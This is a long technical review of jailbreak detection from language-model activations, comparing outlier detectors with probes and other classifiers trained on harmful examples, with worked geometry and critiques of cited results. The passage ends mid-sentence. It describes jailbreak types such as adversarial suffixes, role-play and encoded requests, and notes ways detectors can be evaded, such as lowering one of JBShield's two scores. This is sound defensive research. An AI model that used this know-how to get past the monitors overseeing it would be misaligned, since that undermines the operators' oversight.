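# Detecting jailbreaks from a model's activations: outlier detection compared with learned harmful regions

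## What the two kinds of detector look for inside a model

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around this training. People keep finding new jailbreaks, so companies that run chat models often add a detector, a separate check that flags suspicious prompts for blocking or closer review.

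The obvious detector is a second language model that reads the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A cheaper detector uses the first model's activations, which are numbers it computes anyway while processing the prompt. A small classifier trained on activations is called a probe. At detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes from Kramár's team at Google DeepMind did about as well as full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now runs probes of this kind on Gemini.

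A one-class detector, also called an outlier detector or out-of-distribution detector, records where the activations of ordinary, harmless prompts lie and flags any new prompt whose activations lie far from them. It needs no examples of attacks. The second kind of detector is a classifier trained on prompts labeled harmless or harmful. It learns which region of activation space the harmful prompts occupy and flags any new prompt whose activations fall there.

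### From prompt to vector

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking in a token's current vector, computing something from it, and adding the result back. A token's activation at a given layer is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers below have added. The activation has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

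The attention part of each layer moves information between tokens, and in the usual chat model it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?", the vector for "kill" can't contain anything about Python at any layer, because "Python" comes later, but the vector for the question mark can include information from the whole question. This is the main reason detectors so often read the last token of the prompt.

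The choice of layer also matters. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, describe a progression from local grammar in the early layers to meaning in the deeper ones. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, measured how cleanly each layer separates pairs of prompts that are almost identical except that one is harmful (for example, how to snipe bargains on a shopping site and how to snipe a person there). They found that the middle layers separated the prompts best, and they attribute this to the final layers being too specialised for predicting text, the model's original training task. Kramár and colleagues also read a layer from the middle of the model.

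Hua and colleagues also tested which tokens the detector should read. On LLaVA, an open model that accepts images and text, a detector that read only the last token ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 98% of the time. Averaging the vectors of the last five tokens lowered this to between 91 and 93%, and averaging over the whole prompt lowered it to about 73%. They attribute the drop to dilution, because most tokens in a prompt carry no information about harm and averaging weakens the signal from the few that do.

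"The last token" can mean the last token of the user's request or the last token of the template that software wraps around the request before it reaches a chat model. The template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) calls post-instruction tokens. Zhao (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the two positions. Attention gives both access to the whole request, but prompts cluster by whether they are harmful at the first position, and by whether the model goes on to refuse at the second. In a LessWrong post of the same title, the researchers add that models refuse harmful requests much less often without the template tokens, which suggests that the model sometimes forms its refusal at those tokens. This difference matters for a jailbreak detector because a successful jailbreak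 is by definition a prompt that the model does not refuse.

Some detectors score every token. Kramár and colleagues do this for Gemini, where a prompt can run to a million tokens and the harmful part may be a single line. Accuracy then depends heavily on how the detector combines the token scores. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long code. The probe they chose takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, and it missed 3% of them.

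A model has to process the entire prompt before it can produce the first word of a reply, so the activations that a detector needs exist before any answer does. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that they work on detection because it blocks a harmful prompt before the model produces anything unsafe. Detection also adds little computation. In Hua and colleagues' benchmark, the detectors added between 4 and 5.5% to the time the model took to process the prompt, and every blocked prompt saves the computation needed to generate an answer.

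A detector can also keep reading activations while the model answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that attacks which scatter a request in fragments often become detectable only once the model starts putting the fragments back together. Serving software such as *Undercurrent* (2026) lets a probe stop an answer midway. Diffusion language models are unusual in having answer positions from the outset, because they start with an answer made up entirely of masked tokens and fill it in over several steps. The method in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses the activations at those still-masked positions together with the activations of the prompt.

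### Three kinds of jailbreak

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. An automated search finds the string by keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and the result often looks like gibberish.

A role-play jailbreak puts the request inside a persona, story or scenario written in fluent language. Kramár and colleagues built a test set of narrative prompts by having a model rewrite cyberattack requests. They then had to check that the responses were still harmful, since turning a request into a story can remove its harmful content.

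A disguised prompt (often called "obfuscated" in the literature) hides the text of the request by encoding it, splitting it up, translating it or rewording it. Disguise can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and also disguised the answer, and found that Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other.

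Zhang and colleagues, following earlier work, trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. First, a model's training to be safe can conflict with its training to follow instructions, and a prompt can lead the model to follow a harmful instruction. Suffixes and role-play seem mostly to exploit this conflict. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model learned to read before it, so a harmful request can be disguised in a form that safety training didn't cover.

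### Recall, false alarms and the trouble with AUROC

A detector gives each prompt a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which it flags the prompt. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. AUROC leaves the threshold out of it: it is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. (Hua and colleagues' 98% and 73% for the two ways of reading LLaVA are AUROCs.)

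Researchers often lead with AUROC, which is a fine summary of how well a detector ranks prompts. But an operator has to run the detector at one threshold, and because nearly all traffic is harmless, that threshold should flag very few harmless prompts. In Hua and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, the best detector by AUROC scored 98.6%. At the threshold they chose, it caught 97.2% of attacks but also flagged 15.2% of harmless prompts. If a service received a million prompts a day and a thousand were attacks, the detector would catch 972 attacks and stop about 152,000 harmless prompts, or about 156 for every attack caught.

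They chose that threshold for an equal mix of attacks and harmless prompts, and they note that an operator could set a stricter one, with less than 1% false positives. They expect recall to stay high there because the AUROC is high, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall at a low false positive rate. A detector that scored every attack above 98.6% of harmless prompts and below the other 1.4% would have an AUROC of 98.6%, yet it would catch no attacks at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. A detector comes closer to this extreme case whenever some kind of harmless prompt scores higher than real attacks do, as innocent questions in alarming words might.

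The relevant measure is therefore recall at a fixed, low false positive rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, its probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and a language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a public chat service. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their earlier classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system, which includes probes, flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Its predecessor had refused 0.38%, which limited its usefulness. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They count a false alarm on a harmless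 cybersecurity question that resembles an attack less than half as much as a missed attack.

A false positive rate also depends on the harmless prompts used to measure it. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds at a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from a single public collection, so ten prompts determine where each threshold falls. The same threshold could give quite a different rate on another service's harmless prompts.

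### Four prompts on a plane

A two-dimensional example shows how the two kinds of detector can disagree. Suppose harmless prompts scatter around (0,0) and harmful ones around (4,0), both in round, bell-shaped clouds with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 in each direction.

The developer of the one-class detector has only the harmless cloud. In a cloud of this shape, the share of points farther than r from the centre is e^(−r²/2), which is 5% at r = 2.45, so the detector flags any prompt farther out than that. The developer of the classifier has both clouds. Because they have the same shape, a point fits the harmful cloud better when it is closer to (4,0) than to (0,0), which means its first coordinate is above 2. The classifier ignores the second coordinate because it cancels out of the comparison.

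Both detectors work well on prompts from these two clouds, but prompts from elsewhere cause problems. The one-class detector catches about 96% of the harmful prompts from the clouds at its 5% false positive rate. The classifier catches 97.7% and flags 2.3% of the harmless ones. Moving the classifier's line to 1.64 would raise its false positive rate to 5% and its recall to 99%, without changing any of the verdicts in the table.

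| Prompt | Position | Distance from (0,0) | One-class detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (4,0) | 4.0 | Catches it | Catches it |
| Rare harmless prompt | (0,5) | 5.0 | Flags it wrongly | Lets it through |
| Attack away from both clusters | (1,4) | 4.1 | Catches it | Misses it |
| Attack among harmless prompts | (1,1) | 1.4 | Misses it | Misses it |

The rare harmless prompt at (0,5) might be a question in a language, or from a profession, that the developer's sample left out. If harmless traffic formed one round cloud, only about one prompt in 270,000 would fall this far out, and flagging it would affect very few users. But real traffic is more clustered, so the prompts of a whole community of users could fall at (0,5), and the one-class detector would flag all of them.

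The attack at (1,4) is the best argument for having a one-class detector. It represents a new kind of jailbreak that resembles neither ordinary prompts nor the labelled harmful ones (it is 5 away from the centre of the harmful cloud). The classifier uses the first coordinate, which is 1 here, so it misses the attack.

Changing either detector's threshold to fix one error causes others. The one-class detector would need a threshold of 5 to let the harmless prompt at (0,5) through, and it would then miss the attack at (1,4) and even the plain harmful request at (4,0). The classifier would have to move its line below 1 to catch the attack at (1,4), and it would then flag at least 16% of ordinary harmless prompts. The difference between the detectors is presumably larger with thousands of dimensions, because a linear classifier still measures position along a single direction, while a one-class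 detector responds to deviations in any direction. Most kinds of deviation have nothing to do with harm.

Both detectors fail at (1,1) because an attack there looks like a harmless prompt. Detecting it would require different information, perhaps from another layer or token, or from the model's answer.

Which approach works better therefore depends on how often real harmless prompts fall out at (0,5), and how often real attacks fall at (1,4), far from everything else, or at (1,1), among the harmless prompts.

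## Detectors that learn only what ordinary prompts look like

In the plane example, the one-class detector needed only the centre and spread of the cloud of harmless prompts. A real detector works in thousands of dimensions, where even the spread is hard to estimate.

### From harmless prompts to a threshold

The developer starts by collecting harmless prompts, often from public collections such as Alpaca (instructions written by a language model) and Dolly (instructions written by a company's employees). The developer runs each prompt through the protected model and saves one activation, usually the last token's activation at a middle layer. The developer then fits a statistical model of where these activations lie. The fitted model gives a new activation a higher score the less it resembles the saved ones.

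The developer then scores a second batch of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at a quantile of those scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of the batch. The second batch should be separate from the first, because a fitted model tends to score its training prompts as more ordinary than new ones. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) uses the 95th percentile. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the 90th, which flags one harmless prompt in ten.

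*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested whether such a rate carries over to other harmless prompts, using the detector from Zhang and colleagues with a threshold set on Dolly for 5% false positives. The detector flagged close to 5% of new Dolly prompts but more than 5% of prompts from real users, which scored higher. Setting the threshold on an equally large sample from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, gave a lower false positive rate, so the excess wasn't due to sample size. An operator would do better to set the threshold on its own traffic, but real traffic contains attacks, and any included in the sample make similar attacks look ordinary.

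### Four ways to score a prompt

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an activation z lies from the centre μ of the harmless activations, in units of their own spread in each direction:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. Suppose harmless prompts have a spread of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tested how well two distance measures separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.4%, against 73.3% for ordinary distance, which lacks this rescaling.

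The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a common size, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A sample of 414 prompts can vary in at most 413 directions. In the other 3,683 directions the estimated spread is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. A large enough sample removes the zeros, but some of the estimated spreads will still be much too small, and dividing by them magnifies the errors.

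The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a round cloud of the same average variance:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ(tr Σ / d)I

The term tr Σ / d is the average variance over the d coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.1 and the average variance is 1, shrinkage changes an estimated variance of 0 to 0.1 and one of 50 to 45.1. Hua and colleagues use the Ledoit-Wolf method, which computes λ from the data. Shrinkage makes the distance computable, but the variance it assigns to directions where the sample didn't vary is a guess. Another remedy is to use fewer dimensions. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to just 15 features computed from activations, but even then the covariance estimate can be unstable because the calibration sample is small.

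Even with a perfect covariance estimate, ordinary variation across many directions can hide an attack that shifts activations in only one. If harmless activations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 independent directions, and attacks differed only by a shift of 5 in one direction, a harmless prompt's squared distance from the mean would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The shift would add only 25 on average. Scoring prompts by this distance would give an AUROC of about 58%, whereas a linear probe along the right direction would score above 99.9%. The loss should be smaller in practice, because real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions and real attacks probably shift along many at once.

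**Nearest-neighbour distance** drops the assumption that harmless prompts form a single cloud. The score is the distance from the new activation to the k-th closest one in the harmless sample:

s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A prompt scores low if it's near any group of harmless prompts, so the sample can have any number of clusters. But harmless prompts on rare topics have few neighbours and score high. Ordinary distance also counts every coordinate equally, relevant or not, and distances tend to become similar in high dimensions. In the 4,096-dimensional cloud above, two random harmless prompts are about 90.5 apart with a standard deviation of only 1, so a prompt's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its farthest. The detector has to store and search the whole sample, but in Hua and colleagues' benchmark the search took only 0.6% as long as the model's processing of the prompt.

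**A one-class support vector machine** draws a boundary around most of the harmless sample. With the most common kernel, it computes

f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) − ρ

and flags the prompt if the result is negative. The sum is a weighted count of the harmless examples zᵢ near the new prompt. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the cutoff ρ. The developer sets γ, which controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance, and a second parameter, ν, which caps the share of training prompts outside the boundary. A γ that is too large shrinks the boundary to small islands around the training prompts, so the detector flags almost everything new. One that is too small encloses the gaps between clusters, where an attack could sit. The choice is awkward because a developer with no attacks can measure false alarms but not recall.

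**An autoencoder** is a neural network that compresses its input to a short code and is trained to reconstruct the input from that code. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖z − R(z)‖², where z is the input and R(z) is the network's output. A network trained only on harmless inputs should reconstruct those well and others badly. However, training does not penalise the network for reconstructing attacks well, and a flexible enough network may do so. It may also reconstruct unfamiliar harmless inputs badly.

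Farzam and colleagues use a simpler version of this score in their detector, FrameShield. They fit it to about 1,200 harmless prompts, rescale the resulting vectors to equal variance, and discard the directions that accounted for 80% of the original variance. The score is the squared length of what remains, so a prompt scores high when it departs from the sample in directions where harmless prompts vary little. FrameShield isn't a pure one-class detector, because its vectors come from a network trained on many harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. The network learns to separate a request's goal from its framing, using pairs of prompts that share one or the other. One version also uses harmful prompts to choose the layer. It classified between 74 and 94% of prompts correctly across eight models.

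### The case for leaving attacks out

Ganguly and colleagues make the fullest argument for one-class detection. They say that legitimate requests, though varied, concentrate in a small part of the space of meanings, and that attacks have to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. If both claims are true, a detector that has learned the harmless region will also catch previously unseen attacks. Developers could then stop updating a list of known harms after each new attack appears.

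Their evidence for concentration is that about 90% of a sample of 10,000 Alpaca prompts, represented as vectors with 1,024 coordinates, lie in a thin shell around the average. But any bell-shaped cloud looks like this in so many dimensions. If the standard deviation is 1 in each direction, 90% of points lie between about 30.8 and 33.2 from the centre. The shell is evidence that harmless prompts form a regular cloud, but not that harmful prompts lie outside it.

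Their detector, T3, runs each prompt through three external sentence encoders, small models that turn a text into a vector representing its meaning, rather than reading the protected model's activations. It computes four features from each encoder's vector and fits either a one-class support vector machine or a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the resulting twelve numbers. The harmless sample has about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. An appendix adds a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, although the researchers say elsewhere that its "safe" examples contain a lot of toxic text.

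Two of the four features measure whether the new prompt falls within the neighbourhoods of any harmless examples, and how many. The other two depend on which harmless examples fall inside the new prompt's own neighbourhood, which extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test. A prompt's score therefore depends on the rest of the test batch. Hundreds of similar prompts from one harmful benchmark lie close together, so their neighbourhoods are small and contain few harmless examples. A lone attack in ordinary traffic would have a wider neighbourhood and would probably look more normal.

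Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 18 benchmarks covering toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks, harmful prompts in other languages and over-refusal. Their main error rate is the share of safe prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval and Davidson, two collections of offensive tweets, the better version of T3 had error rates of 2.0% and 3.5%. DuoGuard, a classifier trained on labelled examples, had error rates of 75.2% and 61.7%, and Google's Perspective classifier had 51.7% and 10.7%. Without the two features that depend on the batch, T3's error rate on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

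I would expect much of the success on tweets to come from the difference between tweets and requests to an assistant.

 Friendly tweets don't look like requests either, so a detector that flagged everything except requests would also do well on these benchmarks.

The error rates also don't fit the definition. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, T3's lower rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. In another test, with 46 attacks and 250 harmless prompts, the rate is 4.35%, or 2 of the 46 attacks. The rates therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 missed, presumably at a threshold that let 95% of harmless prompts through. If so, the paper's claim to cut false positives by up to 40 times is about missed attacks.

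OR-Bench's safe prompts are ones that chat models tend to refuse by mistake. The researchers refitted T3 on 3,500 of them, and it then reached an AUROC of 93.4% on OR-Bench, about level with DuoGuard's 93.1%. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, had a lower main error rate than T3, at 14.8% against 22.2%. T3's results are good evidence that a one-class detector can learn to accept safe prompts that sound alarming if the developer supplies thousands of them. The test didn't measure how T3 would treat such prompts after being fitted only on Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

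### Are attacks really atypical?

Ganguly and colleagues describe jailbreaks as out-of-distribution by definition, but their own results suggest otherwise. They also ran the plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores on sentence embeddings, with the following AUROCs:

| Benchmark | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Better version of T3 | Best classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
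| AdvBench | 27% | 42% | 97% | 89% |
| BeaverTails | 25% | 22% | 73% | 85% |
| HarmBench | 41% | 56% | 81% | 89% |
| JailbreakBench | 54% | 67% | 86% | 84% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 22% | 38% | 83% | 88% |
| XSTest | 23% | 45% | 68% | 84% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the harmful prompts usually looked more ordinary than new harmless prompts. This is probably because many of these benchmarks consist of short, plain requests that resemble Alpaca's instructions except in purpose, while the harmless collections also contain long and unusual prompts. T3's features recovered much of the lost performance, but classifiers trained on labelled harm still did better on four of the six benchmarks.

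A plain harmful request isn't a jailbreak, and arguably only jailbreaks need to distort language. T3 did somewhat better on WildGuardMix, which includes adversarially phrased prompts, with an AUROC of 88.8% on the human-labelled part. However, the researchers counted every adversarially phrased prompt as an attack, even when the underlying request was harmless. That scoring rewards a detector for noticing odd phrasing, and some of the detections it counts as correct would be false alarms in a service meant to answer harmless requests.

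T3's result on HILL attacks best supports the premise. HILL rewrites harmful requests as a student's innocent-looking questions. These should be the jailbreaks most likely to pass for ordinary use, yet T3 detected them with an AUROC of 98%. The researchers suggest that harmful intent still leaves unusual patterns in the wording. But the test had only 46 attacks, and all its harmless prompts came from Dolly. T3 may have recognised HILL's question template, which real students might also use. A fairer test would include harmless study questions written in the same style.

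Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate the preferred and rejected responses in hh-rlhf, which often differ by only a phrase or a word. Every method they tried performed close to chance. They suggest passing borderline cases to a model that can reason about intent, and they conclude that T3 works when its harmless sample represents safe use. This requirement weakens the claim that no list of harms is needed, since someone has to decide which prompts are safe enough for the sample.

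Rare prompts and harmful prompts often overlap, especially when an attack contains gibberish, but a prompt can be one without being the other. Its rarity depends on what other users ask, while its harmfulness depends on what the answer would help someone do. T3's mathematical results show that its features can detect a difference between two distributions of prompts, whatever the reason for it, so a detected difference need not involve harm.

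### Reading the protected model or an outside one

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-class detector for models that accept images as well as text. It uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate model that represents text and images as vectors, so it also works for models whose activations are private. GPT-4o turns written content policies into a bank of unsafe concepts, such as "data breaches" under privacy. JailDAM measures how similar a new input is to each concept, and an autoencoder trained on harmless inputs tries to reconstruct this list of similarities. JailDAM treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. Although it trains on no harmful examples, it starts from a list of harms.

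JailDAM also updates its concept bank during use. For some new inputs, it finds the most similar stored concepts, subtracts their weighted average from the input's embedding, and stores the remainder in place of the least-used concept. This raised its AUROC from 83.8% to 94.5% on FigStep, an attack that hides requests in images of text, and by 2 to 4 points on two other benchmarks.

Hua and colleagues used JailDAM's own test to check whether such a complex method is necessary. They fitted two simple detectors to 414 harmless examples from MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about images. One detector used a Mahalanobis distance with a regularised covariance, and the other used a distance based on the three nearest neighbours. They fitted each detector twice, once to activations from layer 16 of LLaVA, the protected model, and once to embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model for text and images.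 The test combined the remaining fifth of MM-Vet with attacks from three other benchmarks.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA, layer 16 | 99.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA embeddings | 97.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | LLaVA, layer 16 | 96.4% |
| JailDAM | CLIP embeddings | 95.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | FLAVA embeddings | 88.7% |

Both simple detectors did better on the protected model's activations than on FLAVA's embeddings, by 1.7 points for Mahalanobis distance and 7.7 for nearest neighbours. The choice of score mattered about as much, since switching from nearest neighbours to Mahalanobis distance on FLAVA's embeddings gained 9 points. With that switch, the FLAVA detector beat JailDAM without needing access to the protected model.

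But the test was easy, because all the harmless prompts came from one dataset and all the attacks came from others. A detector could score 99% by recognising MM-Vet and flagging everything else. Hua and colleagues make this point with two-dimensional plots of the activations, in which MM-Vet and the attacks formed clearly separate groups, but adding more harmless datasets produced substantial overlap. They also found that JailDAM flagged many harmless inputs of kinds it hadn't seen, so they turned to a score that also uses harmful examples.

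On the harder benchmark, a logistic classifier on FLAVA embeddings reached an AUROC of only 61.7%, even with labelled training data, while the paper's own detectors reached about 98% on LLaVA's activations. Those detectors also used a trained projection, so the gap isn't due to the activations alone. But the gap is much wider than on the easy test, which suggests that the protected model's activations help most when the harmless prompts are varied.

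The detector from Zhang and colleagues, the one in *Revisiting JBShield*, and FrameShield also read the protected model's activations. T3 and JailDAM use only the outputs of outside encoders, so they can be used with any model. However, an outside encoder may not represent a prompt the way the protected model does. If an attacker encodes a request in a form that the protected model can decode and the encoder can't, the encoder may detect that the text is unusual, but it has no access to the protected model's interpretation.

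## Detectors that learn where harmful prompts lie

A one-class detector treats every kind of unusual prompt alike because its training data contain nothing harmful. With labelled harmful prompts, a developer can instead look for the differences associated with harm. These methods differ in the shape of the region they learn and in whether they can be trained on plain harmful requests alone or also need jailbreaks.

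### Five ways to draw the region

**A linear probe** multiplies each coordinate of an activation z by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for most prompts labelled harmful and close to 0 for most labelled harmless. All points with the same p lie on a plane at right angles to w, so the harmful region is everything on one side of a plane. The classifier in the two-dimensional example was a linear probe. A small neural network, usually called an MLP probe, can learn a curved boundary.

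A probe can be trained on plain harmful requests, without jailbreak examples. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on requests and conversations about cyberattacks, along with ordinary traffic and harmless security questions, and used jailbreaks only for testing.

**Latent Guard**, a detector that Zhao proposed, compares a prompt's activation with the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one:

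s(x) = 1/(L+1) · Σ_ℓ [cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁺) − cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁻)]

Here h_ℓ is the prompt's activation at layer ℓ, and μ_ℓ⁺ and μ_ℓ⁻ are the mean activations of the harmful and harmless examples at that layer. The sum runs over the starting vector and all L layers. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the prompt's activation at one layer has a cosine of 0.84 with the harmful mean and 0.80 with the harmless mean, that layer contributes 0.04 to the sum. Latent Guard flags the prompt if the average is zero or more.

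The harmful examples are requests the model refused, and the harmless ones are requests it answered. A developer therefore needs harm labels and the model's replies, but no examples of jailbreaks.

Latent Guard uses the activations at the last token of the user's request, where Zhao found that prompts cluster by harmfulness. To test whether the difference between the mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts represents harm, Zhao added it to the activations of harmless requests and appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model's answer switched from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction (the direction that best separates refused from answered prompts) generally left the answer at "No". The switch is good evidence that the difference represents harm. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence because,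 as Zhao explained in a LessWrong discussion of the work, the refusal direction mainly makes the model produce words of refusal, and "No" may be one of them.

Zhao also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. A single harmful mean averages over these categories, so it may represent some of them poorly.

**HiddenDetect** measures how close a model is to words of refusal. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, designed it for models that accept images as well as text. They gave a model harmful prompts and collected the common words in its refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They then converted the activation at each layer into scores for every word in the vocabulary, as the model itself does at its last layer, and added any refusal words among the top five. The refusal vector r has a 1 for each word on the final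 list and a 0 for every other word. The score at layer ℓ is

F_ℓ = cos(h_ℓ W, r)

where W is the matrix that converts activations into word scores. If the list has k words, F_ℓ is the sum of those words' scores divided by √k times the length of the whole score vector. It is high when refusal words score well relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

Jiang and colleagues use a few safe and unsafe prompts to find the range of layers that separate the two groups better than the last layer does, then sum F_ℓ over that range. The method needs no training or collection of successful jailbreaks, but it depends on the protected model having learned to refuse.

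**JBShield** requires two directions to be active at once. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, start with equal numbers of harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. They pair harmful requests with harmless prompts at random, subtract one activation from the other, and find the single direction that accounts for most of the differences. They call this the "toxic" direction, v_t. Pairing jailbreaks with plain harmful requests gives the "jailbreak" direction, v_j. For a new prompt with activation e, the detector computes

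s_t = cos(e − m_harmless, v_t) and s_j = cos(e − m_harmful, v_j)

where each m is the mean activation of the group named. (The two scores can come from different layers.) The detector flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds.

This rule lets plain harmful requests through by design, since the model should refuse them anyway. It should also let through a harmless story with a persona, which might activate the jailbreak direction but not the toxic one. However, an attacker needs to lower only one of the two scores to evade detection.

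JBShield needs examples of jailbreaks, though its developers report that 30 are enough. They tested it on PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts to fool another. On the open model Mistral-7B, its accuracy was 55% with 10 examples of each class, 84% with 30 and 79% with 50. The choice of attacks the examples come from probably matters more than the number of examples. When the researchers translated the jailbreak directions into words, they got "sure" and "yes" for PAIR, "character" and "persona" for a role-play attack, and "decode" for requests encoded in Base64. These look like several directions, so examples of one attack might not help much with detecting another.

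The toxic direction also varies between types of prompt. For plain harmful requests, its words included "caution" and "warning", and several jailbreaks gave similar words. But for Puzzler, an attack that replaces the request with clues, the words were fragments such as "pdata" with no obvious link to harm. The researchers conclude that models recognise the harm in jailbreaks, but their evidence supports this only for some attacks.

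**The Safety Polytope**, or SaP, uses several planes. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, enclose the safe prompts instead of the harmful ones. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) gives the safe region as

S = {z : φ_k·z ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K}

Each φ_k and ξ_k define one plane, and z is the activation after a small learned transformation. A prompt counts as safe only if it lies on the safe side of all K planes, so the harmful region is everything beyond at least one of them. In training, a safe example adds a penalty for every plane it crosses or comes too close to. An unsafe example adds a penalty unless it lies beyond its assigned plane by at least a set margin, so different planes can handle different kinds of harm.

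In the earlier two-dimensional example, a single plane at x = 2 missed the attack at (1,4). A second, slanted plane, √3x + y = 5.4, would catch it and still let through the rare harmless prompt at (0,5). Together, the two planes would flag at most 2.7% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 2.3% for the first plane alone. But training would find the second plane only if the labelled data included attacks near (1,4), and the detector would reliably let (0,5) through only if the data also included harmless prompts there.

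Chen and colleagues tested up to 60 planes on BeaverTails, a set of text labelled safe or unsafe in 14 categories. With Ministral-8B, average accuracy rose from 76.8% with one plane to 82.5% with forty, with little improvement after about thirty. Many planes were rarely used. On attacks, an ordinary neural network of the same size was 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than SaP in all three models tested. SaP was better at steering, which pushes the activations back into the safe region while the model writes its answer.

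SaP needs only examples labeled safe or unsafe, so it can be trained without jailbreaks, as it was on BeaverTails. For the attack tests, however, Chen and colleagues trained it on strings from the three attack methods that worked best against each model.

### A judgement of the request or a plan to refuse

All these detectors learn from examples in which harm and refusal mostly coincide, because safety-trained models refuse most plain harmful requests. A detector that scores well on such examples might reflect what the request asks for, or it might reflect what the model is about to do. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tried to separate these. They write a detector's score as

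s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + noise

where J is a judgement of the request and P, the plan, rises with the probability that the model will refuse. Nobody can recover a and b from the score alone, because the model forms its plan from the same request that it judges. The researchers' solution was to compare models that disagree.

They tested 38 readers on 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2, with up to 32 billion parameters. Each reader combined a scoring method, a training set and a token position. The scoring methods were Latent Guard and a variant of it, linear and MLP probes, and several refusal directions. Each reader used the activations at either the last token of the user's request or the last template token before the reply.

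Suppose models A and B disagree about a set of prompts, each refusing some that the other answers. If the detectors built on A and B both reflected only the request, they could give every prompt the same score. A detector that ranked A's refusals above B's 60% of the time would then rank B's above A's 40% of the time. Mishra and colleagues therefore calculate

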